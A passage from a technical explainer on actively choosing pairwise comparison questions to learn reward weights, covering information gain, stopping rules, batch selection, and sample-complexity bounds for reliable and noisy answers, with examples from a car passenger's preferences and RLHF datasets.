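If the passenger unexpectedly chooses B, the clearance question's expected information gain rises to five times its earlier value. Averaged over both answers, the gain is 0.004 bits, below the original 0.005, so information gain still has diminishing returns on average. But adaptive submodularity requires diminishing returns after every answer, so this example violates it.

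The 2019 guarantee therefore does not cover the paper's method, which chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The 2020 article acknowledges that information gain lacks such a guarantee, and *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) also notes that greedy choices may not come within a constant factor of the best adaptive strategy.

The missing guarantee can also make choosing the next question slower. When adaptive submodularity holds, a question's old score is an upper limit on its new one, so a program can skip rescoring many questions. Golovin and Krause found that this made their program about 4 to 40 times faster on two sensor-selection problems. With information gain, a skipped question might have become the best one.

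Greedy information gain can still work well without a guarantee, as it did in the simulations. But when a program only needs to find out which group of hypotheses contains the true one, and observations are noisy, greedily maximising information about the group can perform badly compared with the best strategy. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) proposes a different greedy rule for this problem, EC², and proves that its expected cost is competitive with that of the best strategy. A designer who only wants to know which drive is best faces a problem of this kind, since many different weights can favour the same drive.

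### When to stop asking

Answering questions takes time, so the program should stop when further answers are no longer worth the effort. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question from its information gain. The program asks the question with the largest difference and stops when every difference is negative. The designer has to set the penalty in bits, which means deciding how much information is worth a minute of the person's time.

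The 2019 paper presents this as the optimal stopping rule, and the 2020 article keeps the theorem. The program is right to continue if the best question is worth at least its cost, because asking it does not lower the expected total. But the proof that the program should stop when no single question is worth its cost assumes that no later question can be worth more than the best current one. That assumption again holds on average for a fixed list of questions, but not after every answer.

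The rule can make the program stop too early. For example, suppose the passenger answers without error, and the speed-only, mixed and distance-only candidates have probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. Each question carries a penalty of 0.48 bits. The best available question separates the speed-only candidate from the other two and is worth 0.469 bits. Any other useful question separates the distance-only candidate from the rest and is worth 0.286 bits. Both values are below the penalty, so the program stops.

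A better plan is to ask the first question and continue only if the answer rules out the speed-only candidate, which happens 10% of the time. The two remaining candidates are then equally likely, so a second question that separates them provides one bit. On average, the plan gains 0.569 bits, more than the 0.528 needed to justify its questions.

The rule may still be a good approximation. Bıyık and colleagues used 100 simulated users to set the cost so that the program would stop at about the point where the alignment score levelled off. When they tested the rule on 100 other simulated users, it stopped with total information minus cost close to the maximum on all four tasks. They tried one version in which every question had the same cost, and another in which questions had a lower cost if the two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, because people may find such questions easier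 to interpret.

### Asking ten questions at once

Choosing each question separately can leave people waiting for the next one. In the 2018 conference paper from Stanford ILIAD, preparing ten questions at a time cut the wait in the driving task from 79 to about 5 seconds per question. Several people can also answer a batch in parallel, if the designer wants to learn a group's preferences.

The disadvantage is that no question in the batch can depend on the answers to the others. The ten questions with the highest scores may also be nearly the same question. To prevent this, the paper starts with the 200 highest-scoring questions and compares several ways of picking ten varied ones:

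- Medoid selection sorts the 200 feature differences into ten clusters and takes the most central question from each.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but uses only the points on the outer boundary of the 200.
- Successive elimination finds the two most similar questions, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten remain.

All three learned faster on the linear system than taking the ten highest scores, and successive elimination did best on average. Choosing one question at a time required even fewer questions there, but it did worse than the batches on two other tasks, a lunar lander and the tossing robot. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its optimiser found poor questions when computing trajectories from scratch.

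This difference also affects the timings. The batch programs searched 500,000 ready-made pairs, so part of the time saved came from not computing new trajectories. But a program that chose single questions from the same pairs would still have to sample from the posterior and search the whole set before every question.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker for batches. To remove 90% as much volume as the best adaptive strategy, a program with batches of ten may need 23 times as many questions. The proof assumes that only the best question in each batch removes any volume, so the actual increase should be much smaller. As before, removing volume does not guarantee that the program learns the weights.

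Information gain has a better guarantee within a batch, because the program chooses all ten questions before it receives any answers. It can build the batch one question at a time, each time adding the question expected to provide the most information beyond that from the questions already chosen. By the result for fixed lists, the expected information from this batch is at least 63% of that from the best possible batch of ten. Choosing the ten questions with the highest individual scores has no such guarantee, because it ignores the overlap between questions.

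### Learning behaviour instead of weights

Information gain counts all uncertainty about w equally, even where it makes no difference to what the car will do. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* describes an earlier alternative called maximum regret. The program finds two plausible weight vectors such that the best trajectory under each scores poorly under the other, and the person compares those two trajectories. This can find the best behaviour faster, but the program has to compute the best trajectory for each weight vector it considers, which is often slow.

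The paper proposes a more general criterion. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two weight vectors agree in the way that matters for the application. The program then chooses the question after which two weight vectors drawn at random from the posterior are expected to agree most. The score of a question is

Σ over answers of E[P(answer | w) × P(answer | w′) × f(w, w′)] / E[P(answer | w)],

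where w and w′ are independent draws from the current posterior. The program can use the same samples to score every question, so it does not need a new posterior for each possible answer.

For example, suppose the car has to choose between a fast drive with φ = (1, 0) and a roomy one with φ = (0, 1). The speed-only candidate favours the fast drive, while the mixed and distance-only candidates favour the roomy one. The designer sets f to 1 if two candidates favour the same drive and 0 otherwise. All three candidates are equally likely, and the passenger answers reliably.

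| What the question separates | Information gain (bits) | Expected agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-only from the other two | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Distance-only from the other two | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The two questions have equal information gain. The new criterion scores the first higher because its answer always settles which drive is best. It may remain unclear whether the passenger's weights are mixed or distance-only, but the best drive is the same in both cases.

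The paper tests three measures of agreement. The first is how well each reward function predicts the choices implied by the other. The second, EPIC, is a distance between reward functions that ignores differences which cannot affect the best policy. The third compares how strongly each reward function favours the trajectories in a given set. Information gain is also a special case of the criterion, for a suitable f.

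The experiments used simulated answers, about 95% of which agreed with the true reward. In each experiment, the program asked about one setting and then had to apply the reward in another:

- In an artificial task, the reward had 15 features, and 10 of them were distributed differently in the new setting.
- In a feeding task, the program learned where to hold a spoon by asking about one model of robot arm, and then used the reward on another model.
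- In a language task, the program compared comments from a Reddit forum about veterinary questions, and then judged comments from a philosophy forum. The comments were real, but the 50 sets of preferences were random weights on features such as readability and sentiment.

The new criterion beat information gain in all three experiments. However, its measures of agreement can use examples from the new setting, while information gain uses none. The results therefore show that choosing questions with the final use in mind helps, but not how much the criterion would help if the questions and the final use came from the same setting.

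Choosing questions greedily by this criterion has a performance guarantee only if the expected agreement is adaptive submodular and never expected to fall after a question. The paper does not show that any of its three measures meets these conditions. In the language task, questions chosen using the measure based on predicted choices ended up scoring better on the measure based on favoured trajectories than questions chosen using that measure itself. The researchers suggest that greedy selection may be the reason, since the question that most improves agreement now is not always the best start to a longer series.

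## How many comparisons are needed when answers are reliable

Suppose for now that the passenger always picks the drive with the higher reward, since mistakes can only make the task harder. Each question has two possible answers, so an answer carries at most one bit of information. A series of n answers can turn out in at most 2ⁿ ways, so the program can reach at most 2ⁿ different conclusions. To tell M possibilities apart, it therefore needs at least log₂ M comparisons in the worst case, however it chooses the questions.

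### Halving the directions

Reliable answers reveal only the direction of w. With two features, the possible directions form a circle of 360 degrees, and the first answer leaves half of it. If each later question halves the remaining wedge, it shrinks to 90 degrees, then 45, and so on. After nine answers the wedge is 0.7 degrees wide, so every direction in it is within one degree of the true one. If the program takes the middle of the wedge as its estimate, eight answers are enough to get within one degree.

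Random questions narrow the wedge much more slowly. If the lines fall at random angles, n answers leave a wedge that is 360/(n + 1) degrees wide on average. Nine answers leave 36 degrees, and narrowing the wedge to one degree takes about 360 answers. Once the wedge is narrow, most random lines miss it, so the program could have predicted the answers to those questions.

More features mean more directions to tell apart. An estimate that may be off by up to one degree covers a small disc of directions. With three features, that disc is about one part in 13,000 of the sphere, so the program needs at least 13,000 possible estimates and at least 14 comparisons to choose among them.

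| Features | Estimates needed to cover every direction | Comparisons needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 8 |
| 3 | 13,000 | 14 |
| 4 | 890,000 | 20 |
| 10 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 56 |

At this accuracy, each extra feature adds about six comparisons. Halving the permitted error adds about d − 1 comparisons. The minimum therefore grows like d·log(1/error). *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound of this form by the same kind of counting.

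If the program can use any feature difference ψ, it can always find a question that splits the remaining possibilities evenly. Suppose the predicted probability of A is 70% for some ψ. For −ψ, which is the same question with the labels swapped, it is 30%. As the program turns ψ gradually into −ψ, the probability changes smoothly, so at some point it is exactly 50%.

Nowak proves a version of this for a finite list of candidate weight vectors. As ψ turns, the candidates switch from A to B one at a time, so some question splits them almost evenly. The number of questions needed is at most about 1.71 times log₂ of the number of candidates, however many features there are. The factor is above 1 because three candidates can only split into one and two, and the proof allows for a split that uneven at every step. For 1,000 candidates, the bound guarantees at most 18 questions, compared with 10 for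 perfect halving.

### A lower bound on the squared error

The counts so far concern the worst case. Canal and colleagues prove a bound on the average error. They start from a uniform prior on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. After n answers, the mean squared error of any estimate, averaged over the possible weights and answers, satisfies

mean squared error ≥ d · 2^(−2n/d) / (2πe).

The proof combines three facts:

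1. The uniform distribution on this cube has an entropy of zero bits, because its volume is 1. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.) Each answer lowers the expected entropy by at most one bit, so after n answers it is at least −n.
2. Among all distributions with a given covariance matrix, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, ½ log₂((2πe)^d × determinant). If the entropy is at least −n, the determinant must therefore be at least 2^(−2n)/(2πe)^d.
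3. The determinant is the product of the variances along the distribution's d main axes, and the squared error is at least their sum. For a given product, the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal.

Substituting the smallest possible determinant into the third step gives the bound. The inequalities still hold after averaging over the possible answers. For a target error of 0.01, n must be at least (d/2) · log₂(d/(0.01 × 2πe)).

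| Features | Error before the first question | Comparisons needed for an error of 0.01, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 30 |
| 100 | 8.33 | 460 |

The minimum grows faster than the number of features because the error is summed over all the weights, so a total of 0.01 is a stricter target when there are more weights. With four features, that total is an average of 0.0025 per weight. If the target stays at 0.0025 per weight, the minimum is 23 comparisons for ten features and 228 for a hundred, so it grows in proportion to the number of features.

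Canal and colleagues derived the bound for their ideal-point model, in which w is a point on a map of items and the person tends to prefer the closer of two items. A comparison of items p and q then depends on a·w − b, where a = 2(p − q) and b = ‖p‖² − ‖q‖². The plane a·w = b, which separates the values of w that favor p from those that favor q, lies halfway between the items and usually misses the origin. With reward weights, b is zero, so every plane passes through the origin.

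The proof uses only the uniform prior and the limit of one bit per answer, not the position of the planes, so the bound also holds for reward weights with the same prior.

The bound may be unattainable, however, because the length of w stays unknown, which leaves some error even when the program knows the direction exactly. For a cube centred on zero, a short calculation gives a remaining error of d/(12(d + 1)²). With four features this is 0.013, so no number of reliable comparisons can reduce the error to 0.01, although the bound alone would allow it after ten. With ten features, the remaining error is 0.007. A known discount on one of the drives, as described earlier, removes this limit because it moves the planes away from the origin.

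### Splitting evenly along the widest direction

Canal and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing questions. Among questions whose two answers are equally likely, it picks one whose ψ points in the direction of largest posterior variance. The rule approximates information gain because the large variance means that w is probably far from the plane, which makes the choice easy for the person.

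Their guarantee is about the posterior's volume, which they measure by the determinant of its covariance matrix raised to the power 1/d. Any rule needs at least (d/2) · log₂(1/(2πeε)) questions on average to bring this measure below ε. With reliable answers, their rule needs at most a constant times d·log(1/ε), so it is optimal up to a constant factor. Noise adds a further term to the upper bound.

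A small posterior volume does not guarantee a small error, because the posterior can be long and thin. With two weights, variances of 0.08 and 0.00002 give a volume measure of about 0.001 but a squared error of 0.08. Choosing questions along the widest direction helps prevent this shape, but Canal and colleagues leave a proof for the squared error to future work. In simulations with a four-dimensional map of 10,000 foods, this rule reduced the squared error about as fast as information gain did, and much faster than random questions.

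Putting the plane through the posterior mean takes less computation. If the posterior is log-concave and answers are reliable, each answer has a probability of at least 1/e, or 37%, so the question yields at least 0.95 bits of information. For reward weights, any ψ perpendicular to the posterior mean produces such a plane.

Other researchers have proved bounds on the accuracy of the weights themselves. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives a method that chooses its questions and learns the weights efficiently. According to Zilberstein and colleagues, the method needs on the order of d·log(d/ε) comparisons for an error of ε, which is close to the minimum.

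Ge and colleagues also show that if the pairs arrive at random from a fixed source instead of being chosen, then for many sources no method can recover the weights from a reasonable number of comparisons, even when every answer is correct. Predicting the answers to further pairs from the same source is easier. To keep the share of wrong predictions to ε, the number of random comparisons needed grows like d/ε. With ten features and ε = 0.01, d/ε is 1,000, while d·log₂(1/ε), the rate for chosen pairs, is 66. Both figures leave out constant factors.

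Zilberstein and colleagues combine two methods. The first narrows the space of possible weights quickly but has no guaranteed limit on the number of questions needed for a given accuracy. The second has such a limit, but it grows roughly as d². In simulations, the combination needed fewer questions than either method alone and about as many as Ge and colleagues' method.

One study used a program that constructs comparisons to find out what people want from the system that allocates donor hearts in the United States. Participants compared hypothetical results of the whole system, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after a transplant, instead of choosing between two patients. Participants answered about 40 questions on average. The hypothetical results did not have to be achievable by any real allocation policy, so the program could construct the comparisons it needed.

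### Ranking a fixed set of drives

A designer may have only a fixed set of N drives and want to know how the passenger ranks them. Without features, any of the N! orders is possible. For 100 drives, log₂(100!) is about 525, so ranking them takes at least 525 comparisons in the worst case.

If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, most of these orders are impossible. As before, the planes for the pairs of drives cut the space of weights into regions, one for each possible order.

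The regions can be counted by adding one drive at a time. Suppose k drives are already in place, and let Q(k, d) be the number of regions. A new drive adds k planes, one for its comparison with each of the others. Each new plane is a space of d − 1 dimensions, which the old planes cut into Q(k, d − 1) pieces. Every piece splits one region in two, so

Q(k + 1, d) = Q(k, d) + k · Q(k, d − 1).

This assumes that the drives' features don't line up in some special way, which could only reduce the count. Two drives have two possible rankings. With one feature, there are two possible rankings for any number of drives, depending on whether the weight is positive or negative. For three drives and two features, the formula gives 2 + 2 × 2 = 6, which matches the six wedges in the earlier example.

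| Features | Possible rankings of 100 drives | Comparisons needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,900 | 14 |
| 3 | 24 million | 25 |
| 4 | 39 billion | 36 |
| No features | 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 525 |

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, use the same recursion with different starting values for the ideal-point model. The number of rankings in that model grows like N^(2d), so the minimum is about 2d·log₂ N comparisons. For reward weights, the exponent is 2(d − 1) because the length of w does not affect the ranking.

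Their program takes the items in random order and places each one among those it has already ranked. It skips any question whose answer is implied by earlier answers, which happens when the question's plane misses the region that contains w. If all possible rankings are equally likely, the program needs at most a constant times d·log N comparisons on average. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, it never used more than twice the theoretical minimum.

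The region count explains why the program needs to ask so few questions. For reward weights, k ranked drives produce on the order of k^(2(d−1)) regions, and a new plane passes through only about k^(2(d−2)) of them, so the chance that it cuts the region containing w is of order 1/k². Placing the next drive involves k possible questions, so the expected number the program has to ask is of order 1/k. Adding up 1/k over all the drives gives a total that grows like log N.

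Choosing questions at random loses this advantage. Each region has at least d walls, and each wall belongs to one pair of drives. Crossing a wall changes only the answer about that pair, so the program can't infer that answer from the others and has to ask. A random selection must therefore include the pair for every wall. If the program asks about a share s of all pairs, the probability that it has included all the required pairs is at most s^d.

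For 100 drives there are 4,950 pairs. With four features and pairs chosen at random, comparing half of the pairs gives at most a 6% chance of determining the ranking, and a 50% chance requires about 4,160 comparisons. Jamieson and Nowak conclude that random selection has to cover almost all the pairs.

Most of those comparisons go to settling the last few close pairs, so a designer who can tolerate some mistakes can stop much earlier. If a program has correctly ranked m randomly chosen items and then picks any full ranking consistent with that order, the expected share of wrongly ordered pairs is of order d/m².

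### When no question splits the candidates evenly

With two features, a program can always halve the possible rankings, even if it can compare only the drives it has. The lines all pass through the origin, so the program can order them by angle and repeatedly ask about the middle one. For 100 drives, this takes 14 comparisons, the same number as in the table.

With three or more features, halving can fail. Suppose smoothness is the third feature and the program has a list of ten questions. In each of them, drive A is 0.99 units less smooth than B, but it has an advantage in speed, clearance or a mixture of the two:

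ψ = (cos θ, sin θ, −0.99), for θ = 0°, 10°, 20°, …, 90°.

A passenger with weights (0, 0, 1) cares only about smoothness and picks B every time. Ten other possible passengers have weights (cos θ, sin θ, 1), one for each angle. Each picks A only in the question with their own angle, where the reward difference is 0.01. In the neighbouring questions, the difference is −0.005.

Each question separates one of these eleven candidates from the rest, so if the passenger picks B, the program rules out only one. If each question halved the list, four questions would be enough to find the right candidate, but this list can require all ten. A longer list with narrower gaps would require correspondingly more.

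The example is a version of one in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (Dasgupta, 2004), in which a straight line separates m points on a circle into two groups with different labels. However the points are arranged on the circle, some positions of the line can't be identified without asking for the labels of all m points. Allowing up to k wrong labels does not help much, because it still takes on the order of m/k questions.

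Jamieson and Nowak find the same problem in ranking. In the ideal-point model, placing N items along a parabola creates a region with N − 1 walls. A person whose ideal point lies in that region has to answer a question for each wall.

The earlier argument for even splits depended on turning ψ gradually until half the candidates had switched answers. The program can't do this with the ten-question list, which has no intermediate questions. If it could construct new drives, it could ask about ψ = (1, 0, −0.7), where A is one unit faster and 0.7 units less smooth. The five candidates with angles from 0° to 40° would pick A and the other six would pick B. If it kept splitting the candidates this way, it would need at most four questions in total.

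The same contrast holds when the goal is to predict the answers to every question on a list of m. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, point out that a program restricted to the list may have to ask on the order of m questions. If the program can also make up questions that aren't on the list, about d·log m are enough, apart from a factor that depends only on d. *Point Location and Active Learning* (2020) closed most of the gap to the lower bound, improving on an earlier method that needed roughly d²·log m questions.

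An invented question may need a feature difference that a car can't produce with any two drives, and Dasgupta warns that people can find artificial examples bewildering. A designer who has to keep to a fixed list may still need few questions if the passenger is not one of the difficult cases. In Dasgupta's circle example, the average number of questions over all possible labellings is only of order log m. But if the only candidates are the eleven passengers above, all equally likely, the average is still about six questions.

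Dasgupta also analyzes a greedy rule that always asks the question with the most even split available. When M candidates are equally likely, this rule needs on average at most 4·ln M times as many questions as the best possible strategy. For the 9,900 rankings of 100 drives with two features, the factor is 37, so the guarantee is too loose to give a good estimate of the actual number.

With an uneven prior, greedy splitting can need many more questions than the best strategy. Dasgupta states that, for one problem with 201 candidates, the best strategy averages fewer than three questions and greedy splitting averages at least 50. A less even split can be the better choice if it leaves candidates that later questions divide easily.

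### Finding only the best option

A program that needs only the best option, not the full ranking, can avoid much of this difficulty while comparing only available options. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi et al., 2025) gives a method that finds the best of N options using on the order of k·log k·log N comparisons in the worst case. The number k, called the conic dimension, limits how many options the program has to sort before their order implies that many of the others cannot be best. The program discards those and repeats the process with the rest.

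If every feature is either present or absent, k is at most of order d·log d. The number of comparisons then grows only like d², ignoring logarithmic factors, even though there can be up to 2^d options. For example, the features could be the road segments of a city and the options the routes across it. A passenger would compare whole routes, and the program could find the best one without learning the value of every segment. The guarantee limits the number of questions but not the computing time, and for some sets of options, working out which question to ask next may take exponentially long.

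## How many comparisons are needed when answers are noisy

If the passenger sometimes picks the worse drive, the program may need many answers just to learn which of two drives is better. For the passenger with weights (0.6, 0.8) and β = 1, the roomy drive has a reward of 0.8 and the fast drive has a reward of 0.6, so this passenger chooses the roomy drive only 55% of the time.

Suppose the program repeats the question n times, the answers are independent, and the program goes with the majority. If p is the chance of picking the better drive, the share of answers in its favour averages p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). By the normal approximation, the majority is right with 95% probability if p is 1.645 standard deviations above one half. Solving for n gives

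n ≈ 2.7 × p(1−p) / (p − ½)².

| Reward difference | Chance of picking the better drive | Answers needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 270 |
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 27,000 |

When the reward difference between two options is small, the probability p that a person chooses the higher-reward option exceeds ½ by about a quarter of that difference. The number of answers needed, n, is then about 11 divided by the square of the difference, so a difference one tenth as large requires a hundred times as many answers.

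Stopping early roughly halves the number of answers needed. If the size of the difference is known but not which drive is better, the program can stop as soon as one drive leads by enough answers. For a difference of 1, a lead of three answers gives 95% confidence and takes about six answers on average. For a difference of 0.2, the lead must be 15, which takes about 136 answers on average.

Features can also reduce the number of answers needed, because the program can test the same trade-off with a larger ψ. The fast and roomy drives differ by ψ = (1, −1). With ψ = (3, −3), the reward difference grows from 0.2 to 0.6, and about 29 answers are enough instead of 270. The size of ψ is limited, however, by how much two drives can physically differ, for example in speed.

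### The information in one answer

Fisher information measures how much an answer reveals about w. It starts from the slope of the answer's log-probability as w changes. With β = 1, this slope is (1−p)ψ if the passenger picks A and −pψ if they pick B, where p is now the probability of A. The slope averages zero, and its average square, written as a matrix, is

p(1−p)² ψψᵀ + (1−p)p² ψψᵀ = p(1−p) ψψᵀ.

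The entry of ψψᵀ in row i and column j is ψᵢψⱼ. Other values of β multiply the matrix by β². The factor p(1−p) is largest, at ¼, when the passenger is equally likely to pick either drive. An answer is therefore most informative when ψ is long but the two drives are still nearly tied.

Information from separate answers adds up. The Cramér–Rao inequality states that the covariance matrix of any unbiased estimate is at least the inverse of the total information. If no ψ is longer than L, a limit on the mean squared error follows in three steps:

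1. The diagonal entries of one answer's matrix add up to p(1−p) times the squared length of ψ, which is at most L²/4. After n answers, the total is at most nL²/4.
2. This total is also the sum of the information along the d main axes of the matrix. The mean squared error is at least the sum of the reciprocals of those d amounts.
3. For a given total, the sum of reciprocals is smallest when all the amounts are equal. Each is then nL²/(4d).

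Adding up the d reciprocals gives

mean squared error ≥ 4d² / (nL²).

For ten features and an error of 0.01, this requires at least 10,000 comparisons if L is 2 and at least 100 if L is 20, compared with 30 from the one-bit bound for reliable answers. Each further halving of the squared error doubles the number of comparisons required under logistic noise, whereas it adds only a fixed number when answers are reliable.

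The inequality applies to unbiased estimates, but a Bayesian estimate is usually biased towards the prior. For a smooth prior, the Bayesian version of the inequality adds the prior's information to that from the answers. A Gaussian prior with a variance of 0.1 for each of the ten weights adds as much information as 100 answers at L = 2, or one answer at L = 20, so the two minimums fall only to 9,900 and 99 answers.

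At L = 2, random questions come close to the bound. If w has length 1 and every ψ has length 2 and a random direction, the same formula predicts about 10,900 comparisons. At L = 20, the bound is much too low. p(1−p) stays near ¼ only if the program chooses every ψ almost at right angles to w, and answers to such questions give almost no information about the length of w. The information about that length is (w·ψ)²p(1−p) per answer, which never exceeds 0.44, however long ψ is. This limit raises the minimum from 100 to about 310, and random questions of length 20 would need about 950.

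*Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples* (2023) also finds that noise affects the errors in direction and length in opposite ways. Cutting the noise to a quarter halves the paper's upper bound on the error in the direction of w but doubles its upper bound on the relative error in the signal-to-noise ratio, which corresponds to the length of w.

### Why halving stops working

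Repeated halving can still make fast progress when answers are noisy. Suppose the passenger gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the question. Each answer then carries up to 0.53 bits instead of 1, so the program needs roughly twice as many answers. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes a scheme by Horstein for sending a number over a channel that flips each bit with a fixed probability. Each bit reports whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's current posterior. Nowak's noisy search needs on the order of log M questions for a finite list of M hypotheses. *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (2013) also assumes a fixed error rate in its analysis of this search.

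Under the logistic model, the passenger's error rate rises as the program learns. A question that splits the posterior in half has its plane in the middle of the plausible weights. As the posterior narrows, all the plausible weights end up close to that plane, so they all give the two drives nearly equal rewards, and the passenger is close to guessing.

Suppose L is 2 and the program's estimate of w is uncertain in only one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reciprocal of the variance is then 100, and each answer can raise it by at most L²/4 = 1. Halving the standard deviation to 0.05 raises the reciprocal to 400, so it takes at least 300 answers. The next halving takes at least 1,200. If each answer instead had a fixed 10% chance of being wrong, each halving would take about two answers.

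Better questions cannot avoid this. If the program moved the plane away from the plausible weights, the passenger's answers would be more reliable, but the program could already predict them, so p(1−p) would fall. p(1−p) is at most ¼ for every question, however the program uses earlier answers to choose it. Progress would be fast again if the program could double the length of ψ each time it halved the uncertainty, but the length of ψ is limited.

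The consistency β has the same effect as the length of ψ. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (Hsu and Mazumdar, 2023) derives how many random questions are needed at each level of consistency. It assumes that each entry of ψ follows a standard normal distribution and that the true weights w and their estimate both have length 1. The permitted distance between w and the estimate is ε. The last column leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful.

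| Consistency | Comparisons grow like | Example with d = 10 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| β below about 1 | d/(β²ε²) | 4,000 at β = 0.5 |
| β between about 1 and 1/ε | d/(βε²) | 200 at β = 5 |
| β above about 1/ε | d/ε | 100 at β = 20 |

When β is small, almost every answer is uncertain, and the information in each grows like β². Once β passes 1, only about 1/β of random questions still have uncertain answers. Each of those answers carries information proportional to β², so the average over all questions grows like β. Once β passes 1/ε, answers are reliable enough for the required accuracy, and raising β further no longer helps. The number of comparisons needed then scales as d/ε, as it does for random questions with perfectly reliable answers.

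### Learning from comparisons already collected

Developers of language models often train a reward model on a fixed set of comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a bound for this case that later work builds on. They fit w by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. With high probability, the error is at most of order

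(1/γ) × √(d/n).

The error here is the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and true values of w·ψ over the questions in the data. If both drives in every pair have the same clearance, a wrong weight on clearance adds nothing to the error.

Fisher information gives a matching lower limit. For unbiased estimates, the average squared error in w·ψ over these questions is at least 4d/n. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the language model LLaMA 7B. With that many features and 10,000 comparisons, the limit is 1.6, so a typical reward difference would be off by about 1.3 at best. Learning the weights themselves would take far more comparisons, at least 1.7 billion for a squared error of 0.01 over all 4,096 weights at L = 2. Regularisation, which works like a prior, can reduce the error in both cases but adds some bias.

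The factor γ is the smallest value of p(1−p) that the assumed limits on the features and weights allow. If the largest possible reward difference is R, then

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(R) + exp(−R)).

γ is about 0.105 for R = 2 and 0.0066 for R = 5. The number of comparisons n needed to guarantee a given error grows like 1/γ², so going from R = 2 to R = 5 multiplies n by about 250. Much of this increase occurs because the proof treats every question as if it were as uninformative as the most one-sided question possible.

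A small error on the recorded questions does not guarantee good behaviour. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which choosing the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons, n. This happens because an option that appears in few comparisons can get too high an estimate by chance. They propose a pessimistic rule that considers all the weights that fit the data reasonably well and picks the policy with the best worst-case reward. In the same problem, the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks like 1/√n.

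People can also rank several responses at once. The developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback, split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses became six comparisons. Fitting the pairs and fitting the whole ranking at once both converge to the true weights. For large samples, fitting the whole ranking gives a smaller error because the pairs from one ranking are not independent.

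### Reducing the exponential factor

Later papers often write κ for 1/γ. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the factor in the error bound from κ to √κ, so the number of comparisons grows like κ instead of κ². For R = 5, κ is about 150 and κ² is about 22,600. They note that weighting each question by its own p(1−p), instead of the smallest possible value, removes the factor from the confidence region for w. The factor still appears in the bound on regret, the total reward lost during learning from trying options worse than the best one.

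*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) goes further by removing κ from the main term of the regret bound, which grows like the square root of the number of questions. Rewards in the paper range from −S to S, so κ grows like exp(2S) and is above 22,000 for S = 5. The paper's method, GINOP, chooses both options together, favouring pairs with high estimated rewards whose difference is still uncertain. The main term depends instead on how informative answers are near the best option. As learning proceeds, both options in a pair tend to be close to the best, so they are nearly tied and p(1−p) is close to ¼.

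A lower-order term in the bound still contains κ. It matters less as the number of questions grows, but may dominate when there are only a few dozen. Low regret also does not imply accurate weights. A program that keeps comparing two excellent drives has almost no regret, but may learn little about how the passenger would rank the poor ones.

### Margin and connectivity

If the aim is to rank new pairs correctly, some errors in the weights are harmless. Pukdee and colleagues define the margin of a pair as the difference between its two true rewards. An estimate gets the order right whenever its error in that difference is smaller than the margin. For any threshold k, it follows that

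share ranked correctly ≥ share of pairs with a margin of at least k − (average squared error)/k².

For example, if 90% of the test pairs have a margin of at least 1 and the average squared error is 0.05, at least 85% of the pairs are in the right order.

The squared error depends on connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. Pukdee and colleagues take two reward functions and divide the size of their disagreement about the training pairs by the size of their disagreement about the test responses. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of reward functions. For a linear reward, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of feature differences. If the training drives typically differ by 1 metre of clearance and the test drives by 10 metres, a wrong weight on clearance causes errors ten times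 as large in the test. Because the ratio uses squared disagreements, this lowers connectivity by a factor of about a hundred.

The bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to connectivity. It covers neural networks as well as linear rewards. Because it is more general, it falls only as 1/√n, compared with 1/n in the Fisher calculation for a linear reward.

In simulations with 16 items and a small neural network, Pukdee and colleagues varied how the rejected items were chosen. Connectivity was low when the rejected items were almost always very good or almost always very bad. Accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. In another test, they spaced the items' rewards evenly without changing their order, which made the smallest margin as large as possible. This improved accuracy substantially when there were few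 comparisons, but helped less as comparisons were added.

They then trained four linear reward models on features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each using 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. They tested all four on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which another reward model had labelled.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
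| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

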